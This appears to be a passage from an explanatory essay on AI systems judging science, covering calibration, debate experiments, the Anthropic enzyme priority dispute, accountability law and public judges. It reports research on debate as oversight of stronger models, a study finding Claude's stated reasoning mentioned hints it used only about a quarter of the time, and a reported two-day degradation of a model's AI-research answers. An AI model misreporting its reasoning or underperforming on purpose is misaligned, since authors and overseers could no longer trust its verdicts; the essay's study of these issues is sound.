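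A judge also needs more than good calibration. If half of a field's claims are true, a judge that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Forecasters also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The useless judge scores 0.25, while a calibrated judge that gives half the claims a 90% chance and the rest 10% scores 0.09.

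Researchers tend to replicate findings that are famous or that they already doubt, so the claims that get settled are not a representative sample of those an AI judge will face. A funder could correct for this by paying to test some claims chosen at random.

### Why the important claims come last

A record of this kind is easiest to build for claims that are numerous, similar and quickly settled, such as those about protein shapes. But people would most want verdicts on unusual claims that are slow to settle, sometimes taking decades, as continental drift did.

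Suppose a field settles ten major disputes in a decade, and an AI judge gave the winning side a 90% chance in nine of them. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's true success rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, so this record would be weak evidence of good calibration, even though it looks excellent. With 90 correct verdicts out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 83% to 95%, but few fields have 100 major disputes.

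The company would also have replaced the model many times before the ten disputes were over. A track record applies to one version with one set of instructions, and may not carry over to the next. On BrokenArXiv, GPT-5.5 produced supposed proofs of fewer than half as many false statements as GPT-5.4 had, so the older model's record would have understated GPT-5.5's reliability on this test. The company could keep an old version in service so that its record still applied, but that would mean using a weaker judge.

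One partial solution is to ask the judge about a claim's near-term consequences. In 1984 a judge could have estimated the chance that ulcers would return less often in patients cleared of the bacteria, and a trial tested this four years later. A large claim often implies several smaller ones that researchers can test within a year or two. But success with the smaller claims is only indirect evidence about the large one, and some theories, especially in cosmology and evolutionary biology, make few predictions that are testable that soon.

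### When nobody can follow the reasoning

In the cases so far, a human expert could have examined the judge's reasons. Suppose instead that an AI system rejects a new theory of superconductivity, and its explanation runs to 10,000 pages that no physicist can follow. People could then ask for a certificate they can check, have a second system argue against the first, or take the first system's word for it.

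A certificate is the safest of these. In mathematics it can be a formal proof, and in other fields a result that is hard to find but easy to test. If the system predicts that a compound conducts electricity without resistance at −20 °C, a laboratory can make the compound and measure it. The measurement can confirm the prediction but not the 10,000 pages of theory behind it. Many verdicts have no certificate. For example, no single measurement could show that a diet lowers the risk of dementia by a tenth.

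Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the second method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who doesn't need to follow the whole argument. If one system makes a 1,000-step argument, the other can dispute step 612, and the judge has to examine only that step. The method depends on a false step being easier to expose than to defend.

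In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), two LLMs that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and could quote from it in support. Human judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and the climate, a task closer to judging science. People who heard two AI advisers argue were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than people who talked to only one. On the COVID-19 claims, the debates raised accuracy by up to 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 among sceptics, so debate may be less effective for the people who most need persuading.

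In both experiments somebody already knew the right answer, and the judges mainly lacked information. A judge of advanced science would often be unable to understand the argument even with all the information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to this by having weaker LLMs judge debates between stronger ones. The debates helped when the judge had not seen the text in question. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

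Debate can also fail when an argument has many steps that each look plausible. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described cases where one step must be wrong but neither side can find it, so the honest side can't show the judge the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate meant to prevent this and proved that it works under certain assumptions, but a proof about idealised debaters doesn't show that a biologist could rely on real ones. The experiments also used models that companies have since replaced. Stronger models might be better at exposing errors, but they might also be better at arguing for the wrong side.

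That leaves trusting the system on its record alone. Hardwig's argument allows this, and biologists do it with AlphaFold. But AlphaFold built its record on the same kind of problem it will be given next. If a verdict is beyond human understanding, the judge will have built its record mostly on easier claims that people could settle, and it may be less reliable on the harder one. Acting on the verdict could still make sense when a mistake would do little harm, for instance in choosing which of 500 compounds to test first. Using it to abandon a line of research would be much riskier, because nobody would then collect the evidence that could prove the judge wrong.

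### Who sets the standards

Even an accurate AI judge needs standards, and somebody has to choose them. King's question of whether OpenAI and Anthropic should "be deciding what's good science" is partly about who should choose them. The companies choose how their models are trained, and whoever runs the judge writes its instructions, called the prompt.

Suppose an AI judge is instructed that only a randomised experiment can show that one thing causes another. Many researchers would approve of that rule, but in 1950 it would have counted against the studies by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill that linked smoking to lung cancer, since nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Human reviewers at the time disagreed about how much such studies could show, and the field developed better standards by debating the question. If every journal had used a judge with the same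 instructions, a paper challenging the rule would have been judged by that rule before it could be published.

Musgrave, a political scientist, says critics see AI review as "part of a power play". In their view, established scholars would like AI reviewers both for their speed and because writing today's standards into a prompt would "lock in the permanent victory" of whichever views were dominant when AI review was introduced. Musgrave also says an AI review costs cents, compared with hundreds or thousands of dollars for one from King's paid service. At those prices, many journals could end up using the same few models with similar prompts, even if nobody planned it.

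An AI review tool's prompt can influence research even if no paper is rejected because of it. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that researchers will produce more of whatever the tool checks, even if it only informs human reviewers. If it checks for registered plans and repeated analyses, researchers will put more effort into those and less into better theory or exploratory work, which earn no credit. Some of that would be welcome, since many fields could use more repeated analyses, but it becomes a problem when every kind of study has to look the same.

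Companies can also change a model without consulting the people who rely on it. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Anthropic limited its Fable 5.2 model's abilities in AI research, the company's own field. An Anthropic spokesman denied allegations that the company trains Claude to sabotage users' work. But he acknowledged that it had degraded Fable 5's answers about AI research for two days after launch, and said this was a mistake that it quickly corrected. There may be good safety reasons for such limits, but an AI research journal that used Fable 5 as a judge would have received unreliable verdicts for those two days and might not have noticed.

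One reply is that small groups already hold this power. King and Worthington list opacity and a lack of accountability among the known faults of human review. Mangalam, a biomechanics researcher, describes peer review of grant applications as a self-reinforcing system that preserves consensus better than it makes discoveries, and sees AI as a possible alternative. A few anonymous referees can keep a school of thought out of a journal for years. If an AI judge's prompt were published, the excluded researchers could at least read the rule and argue against it.

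The reply is a good one for a single journal, since an editor with a clear public prompt may well be fairer than one with private prejudices. But science has thousands of journals, with editors who disagree, and researchers can start another if the existing ones shut them out. This freedom also lets weak work get published. If most journals relied on the same handful of models, researchers would lose much of that freedom, and King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push science "toward homogenous arguments and conclusions". The number of different standards in use therefore matters more than whether a company or an editor writes them.

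### The enzyme dispute

AI companies have begun to make their own scientific claims, which gives them a direct interest in how those claims are judged. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in viruses that infect bacteria, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Claude agents looked through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists. One report concerned an enzyme whose gene is beside a long run of repeated DNA. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system on which modern gene editing is based. Anthropic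 doesn't know what the new system does and hasn't shown that the enzyme is active.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published the work, but they had used Claude regularly for the last three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems from Mestre. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

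In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, and thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work, and that the company had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme itself and claimed only to have recognised the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had also found the repeats, more than a year earlier.

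A second overlap emerged in November, when Anthropic reported that Claude had helped find bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow structures in animal and plant cells. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Mestre had been using Claude to write software that models how such proteins assemble, and found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. Since so many scientists use Claude, almost any discovery by Anthropic would overlap with some user's unpublished work. Two overlaps with the same user are more surprising, but less so if Anthropic and that user work on related problems with the same tool.

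Suppose a journal uses Claude as its judge and Mestre submits his paper. A search of the literature would turn up Anthropic's preprint, and the judge might conclude that his finding was not new. Even a fair model could reach that verdict, because Mestre's evidence of priority is in private drafts and messages. To find out what guided Anthropic's search, an outsider would need the full prompts, the agents' records and details of the training data, all of which the company controls. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) uses the agents' session transcripts to argue that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. All the authors work for Anthropic, so the argument would be stronger if outsiders had examined the same records.

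The stakes are high enough to affect people's judgement. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the September announcement, and investors expect Anthropic to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A second Claude agent also reviewed each task before the reports went to people, which is a sensible internal check but not an independent one.

The conflict matters less for claims that others can test. Anthropic's team made 44 candidate vault genes and put them into bacteria. Fifteen yielded proteins that the team could purify, and an electron microscope showed that seven of those formed vault-like structures. A rival laboratory can repeat that experiment without having to trust the company. Novelty, credit and importance have no such test, so a journal should not let a company's model judge them in papers by that company or its competitors. Human reviewers with a financial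 interest already have to step aside.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

When an editor wrongly rejects a paper, the author knows whom to contact. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI judge makes the mistake, because the editor can blame the model, the company can blame the prompt, and the person who wrote the prompt may have left the journal. Undisclosed AI use makes this worse, because the reviewer named on the report may never have formed the opinion in it. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, also objects that authors may wait half a year for reports their own AI could have produced in seconds.

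Most proposals keep a person responsible. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, recommends giving authors a right to respond to AI reviews and keeping human reviewers responsible for final judgements. It also recommends that journals run pilot experiments to measure, among other things, how the AI treats novel or risky work. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a more detailed process for a system that helps researchers write papers. AI reviewers can recommend changes, but a person must approve each claim, and the system logs the decision. That person is the paper's owner, though, so the design makes authors answer for their own claims but doesn't provide an impartial judge. *Paper Pilot* also treats detecting drift in an AI reviewer's standards as an unsolved problem.

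A right to respond is little use without reasons for the verdict, and an LLM's account of its own reasons can be false. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, added hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. Drew Breunig, a software founder quoted by Soha, observes that chatbots nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they made the right choice. Authors should ask for reasons they can check without trusting the model's account, such as the line where a calculation goes wrong or the earlier paper that contains the result. If the judge can't give such a reason, the author should be able to appeal to a person who has not yet seen the verdict.

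The law covers only parts of this. European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An editor who always followed an AI's recommendation would be in much the same position as that lender, but it is unclear whether rejecting a paper affects its author significantly enough for the rule to apply. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI used in certain areas, such as hiring. Reviewing papers is not one of them, although a university that chose job candidates by an AI's score of their papers might be covered. These laws protect people from unfair treatment but don't entitle anyone to a correct verdict on a theory.

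American courts come closer to the problem because they have to decide which scientific evidence a jury may hear. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have considered factors such as whether researchers have tested a method and how often it is wrong. In August 2025, the committee that oversees the federal courts' rules published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the same standard as expert testimony. That standard would be hard for an AI judge without a track record to meet.

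Within publishing, the Committee on Publication Ethics hears complaints about whether journals followed their procedures, but it doesn't overrule editors on the science. The Directory of Open Access Journals may have more leverage, because journals want to be listed in it. According to slides from EIFL, a library organisation, the directory recommends that journals disclose their AI tools, validate them and have people check the results. It is also changing its application guide to require a clear AI policy. None of these bodies certifies that an AI system is fit to judge science.

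### A public judge, or several

A university consortium or a public agency could run its own judge using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and keep the version and the instructions fixed and public. Anyone could then rerun a disputed verdict, and no company could change the judge without warning. But the best open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best private ones, and authors could keep testing their papers on a public judge and revising them until they passed.

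Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. In 1948 the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics, told the country's academy of agricultural sciences that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Geneticists lost their posts, and the state suppressed the subject until the 1960s. Genetics survived because biologists in other countries kept working on it. A single worldwide judge under political control could do more damage than Lysenko did, because its verdicts would apply in every country.

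Several judges under different owners would therefore be safer than one, as long as they don't all fail in the same way. Using models from three companies provides less protection than it seems to. A journal would gain more by combining different methods, such as one system that reruns the analysis, another that compares the numbers with earlier measurements, and a person who decides whether any discrepancy matters. It could also publish each verdict with that judge's record in the field. Readers who saw two judges disagree would at least know the claim was still open.
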